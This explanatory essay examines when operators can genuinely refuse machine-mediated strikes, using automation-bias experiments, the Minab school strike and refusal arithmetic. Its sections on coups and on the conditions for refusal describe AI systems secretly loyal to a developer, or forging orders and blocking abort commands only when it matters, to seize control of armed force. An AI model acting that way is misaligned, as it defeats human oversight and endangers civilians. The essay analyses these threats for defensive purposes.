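# Conditions under which a human operator can genuinely refuse a machine-mediated strike

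## What does it take to refuse a strike that a machine has prepared?

A machine-mediated strike is an attack in which software does at least one of the following: picks out vehicles in drone video, proposes targets, steers weapons, or carries orders and images between people and the weapon. Armed forces that carry out such strikes usually say that a person can still refuse. That person is the operator, who sits at a control station and whose action or inaction lets a particular strike go ahead or stops it. How far the operator can genuinely refuse depends partly on the weapon, and at least as much on what the operator can see and what other people do after the refusal.

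### Where a person stands in an attack

An attack has six basic steps: find, identify, decide, release, guide and impact. Military doctrine divides the process more finely, and the legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes two routes in NATO doctrine. Staff list the targets they know about in advance over six phases, checking the intelligence behind each candidate and whether the law permits an attack on it. The crew that carries out the attack must then obtain positive identification, which means establishing that the target in front of them is the one on the list. For targets that turn up during an operation, the sequence is shorter: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Sari argues that both routes narrow the candidates repeatedly, with no single decision point. An operator who refuses at the end therefore rejects only the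 last of many selections, after other people or programs have made the earlier ones out of the operator's sight.

Software already does parts of this work. The US military's Project Maven uses image recognition to detect and track objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data before raising an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address. According to Sari, no existing system fully automates target selection, though some leave the person little to do except confirm.

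Armed forces operate such weapons in three main ways. In teleoperation, a person flies or drives the weapon platform remotely and releases the weapon. In supervised autonomy, the system selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can intervene. US Directive 3000.09 counts these supervised weapons as autonomous. In autonomous terminal engagement, the weapon guides itself over the last stretch to the target, with or without a radio link to a person.

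| Step | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous terminal engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, often with software that marks objects | System | Operator, often with software that marks objects |
| Identify | Operator, from the video | System, by matching sensor data to a target profile | Operator, before the last stretch |
| Decide | Operator or commander | System, within limits that people set earlier | Operator or commander |
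| Release | Operator | System, unless the supervisor intervenes | Operator |
| Guide | Operator or weapon | System; the supervisor may abort | Weapon; the operator may abort while a link holds |

To abort is to send a command that stops an attack already under way, before impact. The table does not show what happens when the operator does nothing, which is an important difference between the cases. A remote pilot who does nothing releases no weapon, so hesitation favours the people on the ground, whereas a supervisor who does nothing lets the strike proceed. With a weapon that guides itself at the end, doing nothing prevents the strike until release, after which only an abort can stop it.

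Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* ranks human control on five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini, fellow members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, restate these levels with small changes in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. At level 1, a human selects the target and initiates the attack. At level 2, a program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects the target and a human must approve the attack. At level 4, the program selects and engages the target, but a human can override it and abort the attack. At level 5, no human takes part after activation.

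Supervised autonomy is level 4. Teleoperation looks like level 1 until software starts marking targets for the pilot, which makes it level 2 or 3. Autonomous terminal engagement fits the scale badly, because the levels depend on who picks the target, and here a person may well have picked it. But once the link is lost, that person has no more control over the strike than someone at level 5.

### Two parts of a genuine refusal

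An operator can genuinely refuse a strike if they would refuse it when it was wrong and their refusal would stop it. A strike may be wrong because the system has misidentified the target, because the law forbids the attack, or because the person who ordered it had no authority to do so.

Either part can fail without the other. Sharkey describes people loading muckrakes onto a truck, whom a hurried observer mistakes for fighters loading rifles. An operator with a working abort button will not press it if the screen shows rifles. Another operator may see the rakes and refuse, only for a commander to pass the task to someone else. Substitution means getting around a refusal this way, by giving the task to another operator or to a machine. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make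 a difference. Its examples are stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces where nobody takes account of what the human does.

Both parts concern what would happen in a case that may not have arisen yet, so genuine refusal is hard to verify from records. A log of five hundred approvals and no refusals could come from a careful operator who had five hundred sound targets or from one who approves everything. A high count of refusals doesn't prove much either. An operator who refused every strike would refuse the strikes that should be refused, but no armed force would keep that operator at the console for long, and the replacement might be chosen for compliance.

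### Soldiers as a check on power

People have long relied on refusal to limit power as well as to catch mistakes. Anyone who wanted to seize power by force has needed many others to carry the weapons, and some of them might refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar regard human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power, and argue that military automation could remove it.

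They argue that a coup today requires soldiers' cooperation, and that attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Machines that fully replace soldiers would not have to be persuaded, so whoever controls enough of them could attempt a coup with no human supporters. That control could come from the command structure, a loyalty that the developer secretly trained into the software, or hacking. The army would not have to consist entirely of machines, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

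The historical premise is weaker than it seems, because soldiers have often gone along with coups. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the coup has already succeeded, or they call the generals together, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. On this account, whether soldiers refuse depends less on individual conscience than on what each expects the others to do. An operator alone at a console may object to a strike on grounds of conscience but have no idea what anyone else will do.

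This objection doesn't refute the part of the argument about machines, and may strengthen it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says he thinks a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine tenths default to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and colleagues write mainly about human plotters, but much of what they say also applies to a would-be AI controller, meaning an AI system that tries to direct armed force against the will of those entitled to command it. Like human plotters, such a system needs people who cooperate, knowingly or not, as long as a person must release each weapon. Davidson and colleagues mention one way it might get around this limit. Humans stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to share their aims, succeed for a while, and then lose power to those systems.

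The analogy fails because an AI system, unlike a head of state, cannot openly give orders and claim a legal right to give them. An operator who knew that an order came from an AI system would have an easy reason to refuse, so the system would have to use deception, such as a forged order or false information about the target. A soldier's reluctance to obey illegal orders offers no protection against an order that looks legal. Human plotters can use deception too. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack an AI advice system so that it tells all military personnel that a coup already has broad support. An AI system that already supplies the operator's information would not need to break in first, as those officers do.

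The AI case looks more distant than the human one for two further reasons. Davidson expects AI systems secretly loyal to a person to become feasible before systems that hide goals of their own, because a developer can train the loyal system on the tests it will face, while a system with its own goals would have to work out how to pass them without help. Armed forces also run hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment. Davidson tells AXRP that a company plotting a coup might find it impossible to bring all of this under one hidden controller. A machine would face the same obstacle.

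The original argument also has a gap that matters more for operators than any of this. Forethought is most concerned with armies in which robots have replaced the soldiers, but a machine-mediated strike still involves a human. If that human cannot refuse in the full sense, the check that refusal provides is already gone, even though no soldier has been replaced.

### What a refusal needs

The definition implies five conditions. To refuse the wrong strike and allow the right one, the operator must perceive a difference between them, which requires accurate information. The operator also needs time to notice the difference and act on it, and the weapon determines how much time is available. For a refusal to prevent the strike, the operator needs the authority to stop it, meaning a command that works and an organisation that honours it.

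Those three conditions are usually not enough, because the machine is rarely a passive instrument and the operator is rarely the only person available. The system often both supplies the operator's information and carries the stop command, so one fault can compromise both, and an AI system able to deceive its overseers could compromise both deliberately. The fourth condition is therefore independence from the system, which requires an independent channel, meaning a source of information or a way to stop the weapon that the system can neither alter nor block. Forethought recommends a similar safeguard for autonomous weapons: a remote off-switch in human hands, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

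The fifth condition, variety among operators, addresses substitution. If every operator has the same training, screen and superior, whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second. This condition is the least secure of the five because a more varied pool also contains more people who will approve the strike. Variety therefore helps only where one refusal binds the other operators or where several people must agree. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons before the orders take effect.

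Sterz and colleagues arrive at a different list, because they ask when human oversight of any high-risk AI system reduces risk. They name four conditions:

- causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk
- self-control: the person can decide on an action and follow through with it
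- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is responsibility plus the right intentions. Causal power and epistemic access correspond roughly to authority and information. The other two require an operator who is alert and willing, which the five conditions take for granted. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also point to role conflicts, in which the overseer has a second duty that conflicts with oversight. An operator whose unit expects a steady rate of strikes faces much the same conflict.

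Sterz and colleagues treat time only as a factor that helps or hinders oversight. A few seconds' warning may leave the overseer knowing too little, and in extreme cases the override is available so briefly that nobody can press the button. This treatment is reasonable for a general theory, but weapons need a stricter one, because the approach of a missile or the flight of a munition fixes how much time the operator has. The larger omission is opposition to the overseer. Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer with bad intentions, but not a system that works against its overseer, or someone who responds to a refusal by handing the task to another person.

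Sharkey's list was written specifically for weapons. A commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area when initiating a specific attack, be able to perceive and react to changes since the planning, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting it. The list treats time and changes after planning as separate conditions. A general account of oversight easily misses such changes, but civilians may be beside a lawful target a minute after the decision to strike. Few commanders in any war can have had "full" awareness. The list also requires a means of aborting without covering who may use it, whether the same software carries the abort command, or what a superior does next.

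Sharkey judges levels 3, 4 and 5 unacceptable. He objects to level 4 because a short window for a veto reinforces automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says and to miss what it leaves out. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more permissive and would make levels 1 and 2 the default, with exceptions by international agreement, such as level 4 for systems like the US Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome that defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming fire. This exception seems sensible for a gun that shoots at missiles, but it is justified by the type of target and doesn't make the supervisor any more able to refuse a strike.

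### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners have mostly discussed these matters as questions of "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, in a call for the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. It caught on partly because it was vague enough for states with different positions to use. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. Genuine refusal concerns only the first of these functions. Accountability doesn't depend on it, because a court may hold an officer accountable for a strike that the officer could not stop once it had begun.

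UN negotiators now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, kept the older phrase and urged states to act now. Three days later, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states had agreed to keep talking, but opposition from the United States, Russia and others left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

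The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that some versions of the concept are "bans in disguise" because they require control during the attack, which rules out fully autonomous use by definition. Wood thinks people can exercise control beforehand by limiting where a weapon operates and what it may attack. Wood compares this to setting a smart thermostat that can be adjusted only in the morning. If it later cools the office and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill, the owner forgot an obligation, but the thermostat was under control throughout.

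That may be right about responsibility, but the owner still could not turn the heating up at noon. Limits set before launch usefully exclude whole classes of strike, but they cannot exclude a strike that falls within them and turns out to be wrong. Sari raises a related legal difficulty. The duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, so if the weapon finds that target only after activation, nobody can have fully verified it beforehand. Wood also assumes that everyone who develops and deploys these weapons acts in good faith, and that the systems themselves are not agents. The argument has force under those assumptions, but it offers no protection against a system that is trying to bring about a strike.

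### The chance that a wrongful strike is stopped

A little arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. For an operator to stop a wrongful strike, four things must happen in turn: the operator notices that something is wrong, decides in time, sends a stop command that takes effect, and nobody substitutes another operator or a machine. The chance of success is the product:

P(stopped) = P(notices) × P(decides in time) × P(command takes effect) × P(no substitution)

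Suppose, for illustration, that the four chances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.30. Out of a hundred wrongful strikes, operators notice sixty and decide in time on forty-two. The stop command works in about thirty-eight of those, and about thirty stay stopped. About seventy of the hundred strikes go ahead, even though each chance looks tolerable by itself.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.7 is the chance that operators decide in time once they have noticed a problem, which may happen late in the attack. A drill in which an instructor announces the fault at the start would give a misleadingly high figure. Likewise, the 0.9 is the chance that the command works when an operator has decided to use it on a wrongful strike, not how often the radio link works on an average day.

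The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving the strongest factor helps little. A perfect stop command would raise the product from 30% to 34%, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring it to 45%. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. An operator who sees everything, decides at once and has full authority still cannot stop the strike if the weapon is out of radio contact.

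Information and time govern the first two factors, authority mainly governs the third, and variety affects the fourth. Independence affects every factor. If the machine is honestly mistaken, a stop command that worked in nine tests out of ten will probably work about as often when the operator needs it. But a would-be AI controller that carries the command could let it through in every test and block it in the one strike it wants, which makes the factor zero for that strike.

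## What must the operator know, and do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Noticing that a strike is wrong takes information about the target, and some willingness to question an answer that software has already supplied.

### What the operator has to know

To judge a strike, an operator needs to know four things:

- What the target is now. A building that was a barracks when analysts listed it may have become a clinic since, and the owner of a flagged phone may have given it to a relative.
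- Who else is near it at the moment of impact.
- How old the evidence is, and how certain. A confidence score of 0.9 beside a marked vehicle means little unless the operator knows how often vehicles with that score turn out to be military.
- What the machine left out. A proposal normally displays the evidence in its favour. The evidence against it may sit in a database that the software never searched.

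The last of these is the hardest to find out, because the screen doesn't show that a fact is missing. If a proposal carries no warning, the software may have checked for problems and found none, or it may never have checked.

Operators can misjudge a target by misreading accurate information, like Sharkey's hurried observer who takes muckrakes for rifles, or by relying on false information, such as a file that is out of date or describes a different building. More time, better training and a clearer display can all help prevent misreading. They do little for an operator with a false file, who may study it carefully and end up more confident than before. The first error often leads to the second, because an analyst's misreading becomes false information for everyone who relies on the analyst's report.

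Automation bias can worsen either problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) follows earlier researchers in dividing it into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Two incidents during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran seem to show one of each.

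### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed mostly children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Much of the public evidence about the cause comes from US officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to journalists. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, gives the main findings. Years before the war, US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility. The site later changed use, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

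Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, also relied too heavily on Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. They had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

The staff had the wrong information, although the correct information had existed inside the US government for about seven years. The expectation about Maven made this worse through an error of omission, because people took the absence of a warning as a sign that something had checked the file. A recent satellite image would have helped them, and a prominent date on the old record might have, but studying the same file for longer would not have helped much.

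Speed and scale probably played a part too. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the school was one of 1,000 targets US forces struck that day with Maven's help. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier case in which twenty people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff during the invasion of Iraq. A staff that small leaves far fewer people who might know that a former military site now has a playground.

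Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but EconoTimes wrote on 23 October that the role of AI was still unresolved. "Recommended" could mean that the software picked out the site from fresh data or that it put an old database entry on a list. In the second case, a list drawn up by hand might have led to the same strike. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human made the final decision. That is plausible, but it doesn't show what that person could see or whether anyone in the chain had grounds to refuse. The crew that launches a cruise missile at a fixed site usually works from coordinates and has no live view of it.

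*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts more weight on AI in its headline than the findings support. The article lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI. US lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

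The main remedy so far has been more software. Palantir changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Keating. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such a check could have prevented the Minab strike if it had had access to the 2019 note or recent images. But it also gives staff a better reason to trust a proposal that arrives without a warning, and that trust will be misplaced whenever the check misses something.

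### The Chinese ship

The second incident ended without casualties. In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, revealed that US forces were preparing to act on the report by intercepting and boarding the ship. This was an armed operation against a nuclear power's vessel, though not a strike.

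The report was false. An analyst who used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo had misidentified it, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, with military aircraft already in the air. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

How they found the error remains unclear, though it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to repeat the success. Keating notes that CNN's account explains neither exactly how the analyst used AI nor how the error came to light. In a more detailed but more partisan retelling, Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence, the analyst used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and the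 operation stopped after someone looked into the report. If that is right, someone caught the mistake by going back to the evidence, which the armed personnel preparing to board could not have done from the finished report.

The formatting may have mattered as much as the mistake, because a report in the standard form looks like the work of people who have checked their sources. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their information was. Schneider said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

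Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but CNN's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published what the chatbot wrote or whether the analyst questioned it. An analyst in a hurry might also have passed on a plausible answer from a colleague. Experiments can separate automation bias from haste better than incidents can.

### What people do when a machine disagrees with them

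Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants in a simulated drone war a robot adviser whose advice was random. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's introduction warned that it was fallible.

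| | Experiment 1 (135 people, laboratory) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than a coin toss when the robot disagreed with them. Their first answers were mostly right and the robot disagreed at random, so when they changed an answer, they mostly replaced a right one with a wrong one. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements with a version that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% with a talking humanoid.

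The participants' behaviour was more reasonable than these striking figures make it look. The symbol had vanished, so they could check the robot's claim only against memory, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification and that the samples contained no group with military expertise. They measured how people treat advice they cannot verify, and operators who receive a proposal without the sources behind it are in much the same position.

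Results differ when people can still see the evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received a suggestion from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

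The predicted chance of switching answers in response to AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because the measure counts switches to correct advice as well as to wrong advice. Participants also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and people who do barely better than guessing are often right to take advice.

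The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues partly addresses this problem by testing future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using rounds in which participants could check the AI advice against the image. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%, but the gap in switching remained after adjusting for this.

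The cadets also sensibly considered how much the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched public barely distinguished between the two. This weakens any claim that people simply obey machines and suggests that training or familiarity can help. But this is one study of students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The cadets only read a description of the AI system on a screen and answered a survey for course credit, with no commander waiting for them to approve a target.

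Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust a far bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because it counts everyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and seems to include people who already agreed with it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 519 trials with advice. The study counts 516, so these almost certainly include the many trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

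*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, found participants wary of a robot's advice, and none reported following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not realise it, and so may not report it. The participants' distrust was also mostly about morals. One called the system "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". An operator with that attitude might reject a machine's advice on whether a strike is justified but still accept its identification of the building as a barracks.

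Together, the experiments suggest that people catch a good share of wrong advice when they can compare it with visible evidence, but do badly at catching it when they can't. This comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. None of them tested errors of omission, the kind that seems to have mattered in Minab.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the experiments with drones and aircraft, the machine's advice was wrong about half the time. No armed force would keep a system that unreliable for long, so real targeting software has to be right far more often, which makes its errors harder to catch.

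People miss a machine's errors partly because of how they search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people searching images in a task modelled on baggage screening missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Someone who has searched hundreds of images and found nothing gives up sooner on the next one. An operator looking for the rare wrong proposal among many sound ones has a similar job.

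The other cause is trust, which grows when the machine performs well. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures keep users alert. Instructors could insert known false proposals into training for this purpose, but it would be perverse to make the targeting software itself worse.

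Asking operators to check everything equally is a poor solution. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had experts in psychology and computer science oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system tended to fail and look there. Operators could do the same with targets if someone has recorded which kinds the software handles badly, such as buildings that have changed use.

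### Ten correct refusals out of fifty-nine

Rare errors also affect how much weight other people give to a refusal. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are wrong. A fairly good operator rejects half of the wrong ones but also mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong proposals | Right proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator refuses | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Operator approves | 10 | 931 | 941 |
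| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 refusals, only 10 are correct, or about 17%. In general, if a share *w* of proposals is wrong, and the operator refuses a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, then

share of refusals that are correct = *wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*)

Five out of six refusals that the commander receives from this operator are mistaken. The commander will soon learn to discount them, perhaps by overruling the operator or asking someone else. If the commander overrules all 59 refusals, the 10 wrongful strikes that the operator caught will go ahead.

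A refusal is a good reason to check a proposal again, even though most refusals are mistaken. A proposal has a 2% chance of being wrong before the operator looks at it, about a 1% chance after an approval, and a 17% chance after a refusal. A second team that re-examined only the 59 refused proposals could confirm half of all the errors, with about a seventeenth of the work of reviewing everything.

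As the machine becomes more accurate, a smaller share of the operator's refusals is correct, even if the operator's skill stays the same. If the operator performs as before, fewer than 5% of refusals are correct when 5 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, compared with 53% when 100 are wrong. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported an error rate of up to 10% for Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants. The commander who uses the most accurate system therefore has the most reason to find refusals annoying.

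Credibility can improve in two ways. If the operator catches all 20 wrong proposals, 29% of the refusals are correct. If the operator still catches only 10 but makes half as many mistaken refusals, the share is also 29%. The first improvement saves more people from wrongful strikes, but a commander who judges operators by how often their refusals are right would rate both equally. An operator can also improve this record more easily by refusing only when almost certain.

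All of this assumes that someone finds out which refusals were correct, and often nobody will. A wrongful strike may lead to an inquiry, but when an operator refuses and the building stays standing, there may be no reason to check who was inside.

### People also misidentify targets without machines

A defender of targeting software can fairly reply that soldiers have always attacked the wrong people. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on Ramos's Ranger platoon. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the gunfire wounded two Rangers. Ramos writes that AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. People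 can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after rejecting an identification by the ship's system that Kahn and colleagues describe as correct.

The objection is right that unaided judgement is a poor standard. An operator who always preferred a first impression to the machine's answer might well cause more wrongful strikes than one who always deferred. But it does not follow that software has already made strikes more accurate in practice. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the AI was introduced. The software may not have caused the rise, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

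An operator can be a useful check on the machine without being more accurate than it, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose that the software is wrong about 2% of targets and that a person working alone would be wrong about 20%. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the person would dispute 16 of the 20 wrong proposals in the earlier example. They would also dispute 196 of the 980 right ones, and someone would have to check all of those again. A person who always accepts the machine's answer would dispute none of the proposals, however good their own judgement might be.

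That difference can easily disappear even among people, as Ramos's platoon shows. The snipers and the machine-gun team observed separately, but they were watching the same mountainside in a long firefight and may already have expected to see the enemy there. Their agreement probably gave Ramos weaker evidence than three independent reports would have.

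## How much time does a refusal need?

An operator with good information can still be too late. Before a refusal can take effect, the operator has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what the screen shows, check it against other evidence, decide and act, and then the signal has to reach the weapon. The refusal works only if all of this takes less time than remains:

notice + understand + check + decide + act + signal < time left

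The time left to refuse a strike runs until the weapon is released or, after release, until the last moment it can still turn away, a little before impact. The durations below are invented, but they show what tends to use up that time.

| Part | Building on a target list | Weapon already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 s | 5 s |
| Understand | 90 s | 8 s |
| Check | 360 s | 20 s |
| Decide | 90 s | 5 s |
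| Act | 25 s | 3 s |
| Signal | 5 s | 1 s |
| Total | 10 min | 42 s |

Suppose the weapon is 45 seconds from impact and cannot turn away in the last five. The operator then has 40 seconds to refuse but needs 42. Skipping the check would cut the time needed to 22 seconds, so a hurried operator will be tempted to skip it.

A time budget that is long enough on average will often be too short, because times vary. If the average time needed equals the time left, the operator will be late in roughly half of cases. Doubtful cases can also take much longer than the average. Suppose an operator approves 980 sound proposals in 20 seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of 20 doubtful ones. The average is about 32 seconds. A planner who used that average as the limit would leave ample time for the easy approvals but cut short every review that might have ended in a justified refusal.

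### Why the window is short

Physical limits sometimes determine how much time an operator has to refuse. A missile that approaches at one kilometre per second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away leaves half a minute, however many people are watching. Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, wrote in *Taming Killer Robots* that armed forces had so far used supervised autonomy only for defence against such threats, with systems like Patriot and Iron Dome. Similar physical limits leave only seconds after a self-guiding weapon locks on to its target.

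In other cases, the operator is short of time because they are busy with other weapons. A weapon may be five minutes from its target, but an operator who is watching eleven others may not look at it until the last minute. A second operator would help here, but would not give anyone more time to respond to an incoming missile.

The time to refuse may also be short because a commander wants a certain number of strikes per day. Software increases this pressure by proposing targets faster than people can review them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would supply targets even faster. If options arrive in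 seconds and a review takes minutes, unreviewed proposals pile up. The commander can then add reviewers, strike fewer targets or shorten the reviews.

When an armed force says that a person has no time to decide, the way to create more time depends on why it is short. If a missile is incoming, only earlier detection would help. If the operator is too busy, more staff or fewer weapons would help. If the commander has set the pace, an order to slow down would be enough.

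Cook makes time one of three tests of meaningful human control, along with geography and discernment. Cook also cites Human Rights Watch's view that a weapon with limited enough supervision is in effect unsupervised. But more time does not help an operator who cannot intervene. Israel's Harpy can search for enemy radars for up to two and a half hours with no operator controlling it.

### How many systems one person can watch

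Researchers who study people in charge of several robots use a measure called fan-out, the largest number of robots one person can supervise. The simplest version is calculated from neglect time, which is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person must spend on it when it needs attention.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

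Suppose a drone can fly by itself for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes the operator can deal with five other drones, so the fan-out is six.

This is too optimistic because it assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or has lost track of the situation and does not realise that it needs help.

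corrected fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits three minutes on average, the number of drones one operator can control falls from six to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. Capacity still fell by 36% when the vehicles were automated enough that the operator had to step in only for exceptions. The sample was small, as noted in an MIT course's slides on the paper, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the percentages.

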